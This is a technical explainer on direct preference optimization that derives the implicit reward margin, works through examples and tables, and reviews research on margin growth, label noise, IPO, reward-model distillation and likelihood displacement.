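# What the distribution of implicit reward margins reveals in direct preference optimization

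## The implicit reward margin and how it is computed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A human or an AI judge has labelled one response better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO has no separate reward model and instead scores a response by how much more or less probable training has made it. The implicit reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Each pair has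 one margin at any moment in training, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs has a distribution of 60,000 margins.

Developers of open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as examples, all from the second half of 2025. He describes DPO as a way to get a solid model, though not the best one.

### From comparisons to a loss

Judges do not always agree, so DPO needs an assumption about how labels arise. It takes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

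P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, so the logistic function σ converts a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%.

RLHF fits a reward model to the labels under this assumption. It then looks for the language model that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take before preference training begins. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities over the responses that the trained model produces. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The best possible model then has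 a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Lambert's derivation shows why by rewriting the objective as the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is infeasible to compute in practice because it runs over every possible response.

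Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, they share the same Z(x). It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains needs only log-probabilities, which any language model supplies. Put the model under training in place of the optimal one, and β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of a response. With y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response, the implicit reward margin is

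m = β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and training minimizes its average over the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes σ of a reward difference as the model's confidence that the first response is preferred, which for DPO is σ(m).

Rafailov and colleagues point out that two reward functions produce identical preferences and identical optimal models if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Preference labels therefore determine reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute level of reward. A chosen response with an implicit reward of −0.5 on one prompt is not necessarily worse than one with +0.5 on another. The prompt-dependent amount cancels in the margin, which is one reason to plot margins rather than the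 two rewards separately.

### How the margin controls a pair's influence

For each pair, the gradient of the loss gives a parameter update that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by β times σ(−m), where σ(−m) is the pair's gradient weight.

| Margin m (β-scaled) | Confidence σ(m) | Loss −log σ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
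| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

A pair that the model orders wrongly gets nearly full weight, while a pair with a margin of 5 contributes almost nothing. The weight never reaches zero, so a pair keeps contributing slightly however large its margin becomes. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important because a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

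Training normally starts from the reference model, so every log-ratio is initially zero, and so is every margin, whatever the two responses look like. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that, among pairs a judge has rated on a 0–6 scale, a pair rated five points apart therefore begins with the same gradient weight, 0.5, as a pair rated one point apart. Any spread in a later histogram of margins comes from training.

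The reference model can also change during training. The experiments in that study ran in three rounds, each using the latest checkpoint as the reference, so all margins reset to zero at the start of each round. The version of the TRL library documented on Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page uses the initial model as the reference unless the user supplies another. It also has an option that blends the current model into the reference every 512 steps. With that option on, a margin measures change since the recent blends rather than since the start of training.

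### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in TRL, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 nats and the rejected response −130. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. After some training, the model being trained gives the chosen response −125 and the rejected response −165.

The chosen response has lost 5 nats, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The rejected response has lost 35, so its reward is −3.5. The margin is −0.5 − (−3.5) = 3.0, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05, so a training dashboard shows this pair as a success.

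Yet the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than before training (e⁵ ≈ 148). The margin grew because the rejected response's probability fell further. Hugging Face describes this as how DPO usually widens margins. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the chosen response's probability falls while the loss keeps improving. The margin would also be 3.0 if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 30 nats and the rejected one's had not changed, so the two cases can't be distinguished by the margin alone.

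### Three different gaps

Papers use the word "margin" for at least three quantities. Two of them are the implicit reward margin, which compares the trained model with the reference, and the policy margin, which does not use the reference. The policy margin is the trained model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the worked example, the policy margin rose from 10 to 40 nats during training, and the implicit reward margin is β times that change, or 0.1 × 30 = 3.

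The implicit reward margin and the model's own log-probability gap can have opposite signs. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats and training reduces that gap to 5. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which counts as a correctly ordered pair at 82% confidence, although the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as behaving like a ranking loss whose target is the reference model's own gap. When the reference model favours the rejected response, that target is negative, so the loss can be low even if the trained model still ranks the pair incorrectly. This is common. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs.

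The external reward gap is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model, a judge or a human rater gives to the two responses. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that this gap and the implicit margin should be equal at the optimum of the RLHF objective, and only there. They also show that the two can differ greatly before that point. For one pair in a widely used dataset, the reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 points higher, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. The reward model was wrong, because the response it scored lower held the correct answer. *Less is More* (2025) plots the two quantities against each other for a whole dataset, taking the implicit margin from a model already trained with DPO, and finds their correlation "notably weak".

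Huang and colleagues define both gaps as absolute values, so the pair at −5.5 enters their statistics as 5.5. A histogram of these values doesn't distinguish pairs that the model orders against their labels from pairs that it orders in agreement with them.

### Units: scaled or unscaled, summed or per token

Whether a margin of 3 is large depends on two choices that authors often don't state prominently. The first is whether the margin is multiplied by β. The margin in the worked example is 3.0 with the multiplication and 30 nats without it. Training code in Fireworks AI's *Cookbook* logs the margin before multiplying by β, while Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* logs it afterwards. In the tutorial's toy example, two pairs have a mean unscaled margin of 1.25 nats. With the pairs and model unchanged, the logged margin is 0.0625, 0.125 or 0.625 when β is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. It is therefore a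 mistake to compare mean margins across a sweep of β without first dividing each by its β.

The other choice is whether to normalize for length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and standard DPO uses this sum. Some variants divide it by the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues do so because longer sequences tend to have lower summed log-probabilities, so training on raw sums inflates the probability of long chosen responses. Their method, SimPO, also drops the reference model, so its "reward margin" is a policy margin per token. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* page lists a length-normalized DPO loss as the default in Ai2's training code. TRL uses the summed form by default and offers length normalization as an option.

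If the chosen response in the worked example has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 140, their log-probabilities have dropped by 0.05 and 0.25 nats per token, a gap of 0.20. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.02, compared with 3.0 for the summed version. A loss that uses per-token values therefore needs a larger β to be sensitive to differences between responses, and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. No single factor converts one scale into the other, because each response has its own length. The sign can even change. If the chosen response had 60 tokens and the rejected one 500, the same total drops would be 0.083 and 0.070 nats per token, and the per-token margin would be slightly negative.

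Ignoring the units of a margin can hide how large it is. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with a per-token loss at β = 0.5 and reports margins of about 7, roughly twice the margin in the worked example. Dividing 7 by 0.5 gives 14 nats per token, which means that the average probability of each token in the rejected responses had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million, while the chosen responses stayed near the reference. For a rejected response of 100 tokens, that comes to 1,400 nats, and the summed margin at β = 0.1 would be 140. Yuan warns against comparing such figures with those of sequence-level studies. Normalizing by length still made sense for this dataset, because most pairs had a chosen answer of about 200 words and a rejected one of under 100, and the model could otherwise have separated them by length alone.

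Numerical precision also affects the margin. Yuan's margin of 7 comes from training with weights compressed to four bits. It was about 3 when measured at 16 bits on the uncompressed base model. Across measurements, the 4-bit and 16-bit margins differed by up to a factor of 3.4.

### What training software records

TRL logs four reward statistics at regular intervals: the mean implicit reward of the chosen responses, the mean implicit reward of the rejected responses, the mean margin, and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ai2's code logs the same four under similar names. Fireworks AI advises its users to monitor margins and says that rising margins indicate that the model is learning the preferences.

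These averages are worth checking. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, from a run at β = 0.1, lists a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021, which is a tenth of the difference between the two rewards. The logged loss of 0.684 fits a margin of 0.0215, whereas a mean margin of 0.0021 would put the average loss at 0.692 or higher. The code seems to have multiplied the margin by β twice.

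The larger limitation is that all four statistics are averages or proportions. A dataset where every pair has a margin of 1.0 has the same mean as one where 80% of pairs have a margin of 2 and 20% have a margin of −3. Reward accuracy distinguishes these two (100% against 80%), but it would not distinguish the first from a dataset with half its pairs at 0.1 and half at 1.9. The pairs at −3 also matter more than their number suggests, because the gradient-weight formula gives that fifth of the dataset two thirds of the total weight in the next update.

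A histogram of the individual margins shows what averages leave out: how widely the values spread, how much of the dataset lies below zero and how far below, how long the tails are, and whether there is one peak or several. *ξ-DPO* (2026) plots a related quantity in different units, the chosen-minus-rejected gap under the initial model, and finds roughly symmetric distributions whose widths differ quite a lot between datasets. In the data for Mistral, 99.9% of the pairs have a gap below 0.45, while for Llama 3 the same share lies below 0.90.

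Collecting the margins takes little extra compute. The training software already computes a margin for every pair to get the loss, then discards it after averaging. Because the model changes with each update, those margins come from different versions of it, so measuring them all under a single checkpoint requires one more pass over the data. The reference model's log-probabilities stay the same while it is frozen, and the training code from both Fireworks AI and Ai2 stores them once at the start.

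Practitioners hope to use the distribution of margins to diagnose problems with the model and its data, but each pattern has more than one possible explanation. A right tail that keeps stretching could be a sign of overfitting, or merely of long responses whose margins are summed over tokens. Pairs that remain below zero after training could have wrong labels, or they could be correct but hard, with the rest of the data pulling the model the other way. A peak that stays close to zero could come from a kind of prompt that training neglects, or from pairs whose two responses are nearly identical, since the tokens of a shared opening cancel exactly in a summed margin. The questions are therefore whether we can use the distribution to tell when a model has overfitted its preference data, which pairs have wrong labels, and which kinds of data the model has failed to learn from.

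## What theory predicts about the size of margins

### The margin that matches annotator agreement

A histogram of margins is easier to read with some idea of how large a margin ought to be. The DPO loss gives an answer for each pair, given the rate at which annotators agree about it. Take two responses to one prompt, A and B, and suppose a randomly drawn annotator prefers A with probability η. Write m for A's implicit reward minus B's. The loss is −log σ(m) if the annotator picks A and −log σ(−m) if the annotator picks B, so the expected loss is

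L(m) = −η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m)

The derivative of L is σ(m) − η. It equals zero when the model's confidence σ(m) matches the agreement rate η, which happens at

m* = ln( η / (1 − η) )

The second derivative, σ(m)σ(−m), is always positive, so there is only one minimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for predictors of any form and notes that it is standard for logistic losses.

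| Agreement η | Optimal margin (β-scaled) | Optimal margin in unscaled nats at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

A margin is overconfident when it exceeds the log-odds with which annotators would prefer the chosen response. If 75% of annotators prefer that response, the expected loss over their labels is 0.69 at a margin of zero, where training starts, and falls to 0.56 at the optimal margin of 1.1. It rises to 1.26 at a margin of 5, and any margin above about 2.4 gives a higher expected loss on this pair than no training. This is not visible in the training loss, which is computed only from the label in the dataset. If that label matches the majority preference, the logged loss at a margin of 5 is 0.0067.

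The definition also covers pairs whose label went against the majority. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A, but the one who labelled the pair picked B. B is then the chosen response, and the best margin is −1.1. If every pair in a dataset had 75% agreement, a perfectly calibrated model would have negative margins on a quarter of them, even though no annotator had made a mistake. Its reward accuracy would be 75%, the most any model could reach on labels from fresh annotators. Reward accuracy close to 100% on training pairs like these means the model has fitted individual labels rather than the annotators' shared preferences.

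### Why one label per pair makes the optimum infinite

Practitioners can rarely compute m*, because most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The observed agreement is then 100% for every pair, whatever the true rate, so the margin that minimizes the training loss is infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, using a true preference of 80%. A few extra labels don't reliably help, because three annotators would all pick the better response about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). When they did, the margin that best fits the training data would again be infinite.

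When the reward difference between two responses is infinite, the rejected response ends up with a probability of zero however large a finite β is, even though β is supposed to control how far the model moves from the reference. At the optimum, the ratio of the preferred response A's probability to the rejected response B's is the reference model's ratio multiplied by exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ), where r is the reward. Dividing an infinite reward difference by any finite β leaves it infinite.

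RLHF trains on the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that its separate reward model usually underfits, partly because developers regularize it, so reward differences stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model, though early stopping can replace some of it.

A toy model that chooses among three actions, with one adjustable number for each, demonstrates the problem. The dataset held one comparison for each pair of actions, and one action won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had given that action almost all the probability at every regularization strength tested.

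### IPO gives every pair the same target

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what training maximizes. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximizes the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this objective leads to a squared loss for each pair:

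( h − 1/(2τ) )²

Here h is the unscaled margin, m/β in DPO's notation. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats, and the loss pushes any larger margin back down. In an example with two actions, a uniform reference and unanimous preferences, DPO ends with 100% probability on the preferred action regardless of β. IPO ends at σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

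The drawback is that the loss for an individual pair doesn't depend on how strongly annotators feel about it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that IPO's target for the policy margin is the reference model's gap plus the constant 1/(2τ). As with DPO, the model can therefore reach a pair's target while still giving the rejected response the higher probability. When each pair appears once and the model can fit them all, full training produces an IPO histogram with a single spike at 1/(2τ). Any spread around the spike measures how well training has fitted each pair, not how clear the preference was.

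### Distilling a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the single-label argument in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, every global minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins on all pairs for any positive β, although a larger β can slow the approach to such a minimum. A model with billions of parameters, trained on a dataset with one label per pair, comes fairly close to meeting them.

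The theorem also leaves the chosen responses almost unconstrained. A model reaches the minimum by giving every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any probability above zero. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to text that is not in the dataset.

Their remedy brings the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the preference data, then train the language model so that its margin equals the reward model's difference for the same two responses:

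( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )²

Each pair then has its own finite target. If training succeeds, the histogram of margins matches the histogram of external reward gaps, including any mistakes the reward model makes. To limit the effect of those mistakes, Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models. For each small batch of training examples, they train the language model to match whichever reward model it already fits best, with a further KL penalty to keep it near the reference model.

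The distillation methods were tested in 2024 with a small PaLM 2 model that summarized Reddit posts. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80% across sets, creating a false link between length and quality. When that share was 50% or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. On a dialogue dataset without the added bias, the gain was small. The ensemble version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

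Adding the KL penalty to ordinary DPO also makes the best margin finite, at least in the paper's analysis of a single pair, but this version did no better than the distillation methods. A finite optimum therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself, and the reward model's targets for each pair probably mattered more.

### How margins grow during training

Real training stops long before infinity, so the practical question is how fast margins grow. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, answer it for an idealized model that has only two possible responses and learns in infinitely small steps. They work with the unscaled margin, Δ = m/β. The DPO gradient from the previous section gives

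dΔ/dt = β σ(−βΔ) = β / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where t is training time with the learning rate absorbed into it. Substituting u = e^(βΔ) turns this into du/dt = β² u / (1 + u), and integrating gives

u + ln u = β² t + C

When u is large, ln u is small compared with u, so u ≈ β² t and Δ ≈ (1/β) ln(β² t). The margin grows without limit, but each doubling of training time adds only ln 2 / β, or about 7 nats at β = 0.1.

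For IPO, the margin Δ follows dΔ/dt = τ − 2τ²Δ. Its rate of change is proportional to its distance from the target 1/(2τ), so it approaches the target exponentially.

Xu and colleagues compared these predictions with real training runs. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA (which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices) on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, each with correct and incorrect solutions. At β = 0.1, the unscaled DPO margin reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps. The IPO margin, with τ = 0.1, stayed near its target of 5. Across seven models from five families, DPO margins ended between 204 and 1,540 nats, and IPO margins between 0.5 and 7.2.

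The contrast between the two losses is clear, but the evidence for logarithmic growth is much weaker. At 7 nats per doubling of training time, a margin of 1,540 would take about 220 doublings, but 2,000 steps contain only about 11 after the first step. A likely reason is Adam, the optimizer that nearly all language model training uses in some form. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps shrink much less than the gradients do, which offsets the slowdown that produces the logarithm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Adam changes the rate and claim only that DPO margins keep growing while IPO margins don't.

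Their more detailed growth data are mixed. In one run, the margin rose about 14-fold, from 11 to 156 nats, while the number of steps rose sixfold, from 50 to 300. Among three runs with more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two and worse in the third. Four DPO runs that differed only in random seed had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats at step 1,000, so the mean margin from one run is poor evidence that one dataset or setting produces more overfitting than another.

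### What label noise does to the margin

Suppose someone flips a share ε of the labels at random. Xu and colleagues average the push from correct labels and the push from flipped ones:

dΔ/dt = (1 − ε) β σ(−βΔ) − ε β σ(βΔ)

The two pushes balance at

Δ* = (1/β) ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

This is the log-odds optimum again, with 1 − ε as the agreement rate and the result divided by β to convert it to nats. The margin grows without bound if the labels are perfectly clean, but any noise makes its optimum finite. IPO's target is already finite, and noise lowers it from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ).

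The measured DPO margins fell sharply as noise increased, but they were about four times larger than the formula predicts. To close the gap, Xu and colleagues replaced β with β/4.4, a value they fitted to the run without noise and kept for the others.

| Flipped labels | Predicted Δ* at β = 0.1 (nats) | Predicted Δ* with β/4.4 (nats) | Measured Δ (nats) | Measured, β-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
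| 0% | infinite | infinite | 1,041 | 104 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 | 11.4 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 | 6.4 |

The predictions with the constant are within about 15% of the measurements. Without it, every noisy run ended with an overconfident average margin. At 5% noise, the best β-scaled margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence, but the measured margin was 11.4, which corresponds to 99.999%.

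The constant does not carry over well to other settings. It fell to about 1.9 when Xu and colleagues trained on full datasets. At 10% noise, the margins were 44 nats on MATH, 41 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 46 on MBPP (short Python programs), all roughly twice the uncorrected prediction of 22. Xu and colleagues say they cannot yet predict the constant in advance, so a practitioner cannot infer the share of wrong labels from a measured margin.

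Even with a reliable constant, the margin alone would not distinguish flipped labels from honest disagreement among annotators. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the optimal margin as ln( q / (1 − q) ), where q is the probability of the label after both disagreement and noise. If 90% of annotators prefer A and 10% of labels get flipped, q is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the optimal margin is 1.5. A pair with 82% agreement and no flipped labels has the same optimal margin.

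### When the model can memorize the flipped labels

The noise result depends on its averaging step. The equation treats a single margin as if it received correct labels 95% of the time and flipped labels 5% of the time. In a real dataset, each pair has one label, correct or flipped, that stays the same on every pass. Averaging is reasonable if what the model learns from one pair carries over to others, so that a flipped label partly offsets the effect of correct labels on other pairs. If the model can adjust each pair separately, Fisch and colleagues' theorem applies, and every margin grows without limit in the direction of its own label, even a flipped one, instead of settling at a finite value.

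If the model learns only what the pairs have in common and 5% of the labels are flipped, the histogram should show 95% of the pairs around a β-scaled margin of +2.9 and the flipped 5% around −2.9. If the model fully memorizes the labels, all margins are positive and the flipped pairs are mixed in with the rest. A large model might well move from the first case to the second during training. The whole dataset reinforces what the pairs have in common, so the model would learn that early, leaving the flipped pairs with negative margins. Those pairs keep a high gradient weight while their margins are negative (0.88 at a margin of −2), so repeated passes would gradually make their margins positive. If that is right, a histogram from early in training is better for finding wrong labels than one from the end.

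Xu and colleagues' measurements are evidence against full memorization in their runs. If the model had memorized every label and the margins had grown as large as they did without noise, the average margin at 5% noise would have been about 1,041 nats against the given labels, or 937 against the correct ones. It was 114, so the flipped labels clearly limited the margins on the other pairs. But the runs used LoRA for at most 2,000 steps, and they report only one margin per noise level. Testing whether longer training leads to full memorization would require plotting the flipped pairs separately and training until their margins stopped changing. The measured margin is four times the averaged optimum, which could come partly from memorization, since a model that fits some labels individually would exceed that optimum.

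Even an ideal model's margins would also reveal only some of the flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a noise-robust loss, finds that with one label per pair, its method can recover flipped labels only where the true margin m exceeds about ln n, where n is the number of pairs in the dataset. A rough calculation shows why. When m is large, an honest annotator disagrees with the true preference with probability of about e^(−m), so n such pairs will contain about n · e^(−m) honest disagreements. This number drops below one only when m is greater than ln n. For 60,000 pairs, ln n is 11, which means 99.998% agreement. Few real preferences are that one-sided, so a list of pairs with strongly negative margins will usually mix wrong labels with minority opinions.

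### Margins that rise and then collapse

An individual margin need not grow steadily even when the average does. Xu and colleagues extend their equation to N pairs that share parameters:

dΔⱼ/dt = (β/N) Σᵢ σ(−βΔᵢ) · (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the direction in parameter space that increases pair i's margin most quickly. A pair with a large margin has almost no gradient weight of its own, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong control its movement. If their directions point against its own, its margin falls.

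Researchers tracked the margins of 50 hard examples during training on 11,600 MATH problems and counted a collapse whenever a margin rose above 100 nats and then fell back below that level. Standard DPO had 4 collapses among the 50 examples, while versions that gave the rejected response 70–80% of its usual weight had 42 to 45. On GSM8K, where the model already solved most problems, standard DPO had one collapse.

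Collapses were often temporary and did not track accuracy closely. On MATH, they were most common with a rejected-response weight of 25%. That setting had 47 collapses, yet its average margin ended at 278 nats and its accuracy on separate test problems was 99.5%. Xu and colleagues argue that a falling margin regains gradient weight and settles at around 150 nats, but this doesn't fully explain collapses, which by their definition must fall below 100 nats. A pair with a small margin in one checkpoint's histogram may have had a large one earlier, so distinguishing pairs the model forgot from pairs it never learned requires margins from several checkpoints.

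### Using label smoothing to set a limit

If noise gives margins a resting point, a developer can create one deliberately. Xu and colleagues do this by treating each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong, a technique called label smoothing. Their loss, TPO-S, applies it to SimPO, the method without a reference model described in the previous section:

(1 − ε)(−log σ(δ)) + ε(−log σ(−δ)), with δ = β(s_c − s_r − μ)

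Here s_c and s_r are the per-token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and μ is a small target margin. The paper uses ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so the predicted resting point is about 29 nats.

Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters were trained on 60,000 pairs and scored on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. TPO-S had the highest average for all three models, at 66.8%, 61.4% and 76.5%, compared with 66.5%, 60.9% and 73.9% for SimPO. Only the last gap is large relative to the variation between seeds. Adding label smoothing to DPO, which has a reference model, lowered scores by about one point on average.

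A sweep of ε on one model tests the theory more directly. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margin fell from 1,605 to 341 nats, in the predicted order, but the margins were still 20 to 36 times larger than the formula allows. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fitted constant and call it consistent with how the constant changes with dataset size. That seems wrong, since their constant had fallen from 4.4 to 1.9 with more data, and explaining these margins would require it to rise. Part of the discrepancy may come from a difference in units, because TPO-S uses per-token log-probabilities and the paper defines Δ from the probabilities of whole responses. A run of 5,000 steps also cannot show that the margins had stopped growing. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 49% and 52% throughout, despite the nearly fivefold change in the margin.

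### When no set of margins fits the preferences

All the predictions so far assume that some set of rewards can match the annotators' preferences. Wills and colleagues examine what happens when none can. Because a margin is the difference between two rewards, A's margin over B plus B's margin over C must equal A's margin over C for any three responses to a prompt, but real preferences need not add up this way.

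Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C. These preferences fit a single ranking, and the optimal margin for each pair on its own is the log-odds, 1.1. But margins add, so if the first two are 1.1, the third must be 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. With equal numbers of each comparison, margins of about 0.76, 0.76 and 1.51 minimize the expected loss. The model is then underconfident about the first two pairs and overconfident about the third, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

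Wills and colleagues measure this inconsistency with the triangle-curl, which adds the log-odds around each triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A) and averages the squared sums. It is zero only when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. When it is above zero and the preference probabilities and scores stay within fixed bounds, part of the excess loss remains however large the network is. A margin that differs from its log-odds optimum can therefore reflect inconsistency in the preferences rather than overfitting or underfitting.

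In theory, reward accuracy on fresh labels falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess expected loss, so an excess of 0.005 allows a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee for finite datasets requires clipping each response's score to a fixed range, and it weakens as that range widens. With 60,000 pairs and margins of up to 10, one sampling term alone allows a shortfall of 47 points at 95% confidence, which is too loose to certify a real model. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, where the optimal margin is infinite.

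Wills and colleagues suggest estimating the triangle-curl as a diagnostic. This would require an unusual dataset, with at least three responses to each prompt and enough labels on every pair to estimate how much annotators agree.

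## Falling likelihoods behind growing margins

A margin can be exactly the size that theory predicts while the model gets worse, because it depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability. The margin is m = β(ρ_c − ρ_r), where ρ_c and ρ_r are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model, in nats. If training lowers both log-probabilities by another 50 nats, the margin stays the same, and so do the pair's loss, gradient weight and contribution to reward accuracy.

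More preference data can't fix this, because preference labels determine only differences between rewards. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss's derivatives with respect to the scores of a prompt's responses add up to zero, so the loss doesn't directly change their average score. The average still changes indirectly, because the same parameters produce both responses.

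When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. In an example adapted from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), a model has only three possible responses and is trained on a single pair that prefers B to A.

| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (in no pair) | Unscaled margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
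| One possible result | 28% | 42% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Another possible result | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0.69 |

Both results have the same margin and loss. In the second, the model produces C three quarters of the time, although no annotator compared C with anything.

### Where the lost probability goes

By 2024 several groups had noticed that chosen responses often lose probability while the DPO loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

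They trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers to exclude complications such as long responses and conflicting examples. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

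| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
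| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability mostly went to variants of the chosen word, which is harmless, but when they were close in meaning, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning. Results were similar with IPO in place of DPO and with models that had not gone through the fine-tuning step, so displacement requires neither the logistic loss nor that step.

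The geometry of the output layer may explain why likelihoods fall. A language model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state, and the output layer holds one vector per token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. DPO on a single pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", their vectors are similar, so much of what they share cancels in the subtraction. The difference may point toward tokens that have little to do with "No", or toward its opposite, "Yes".

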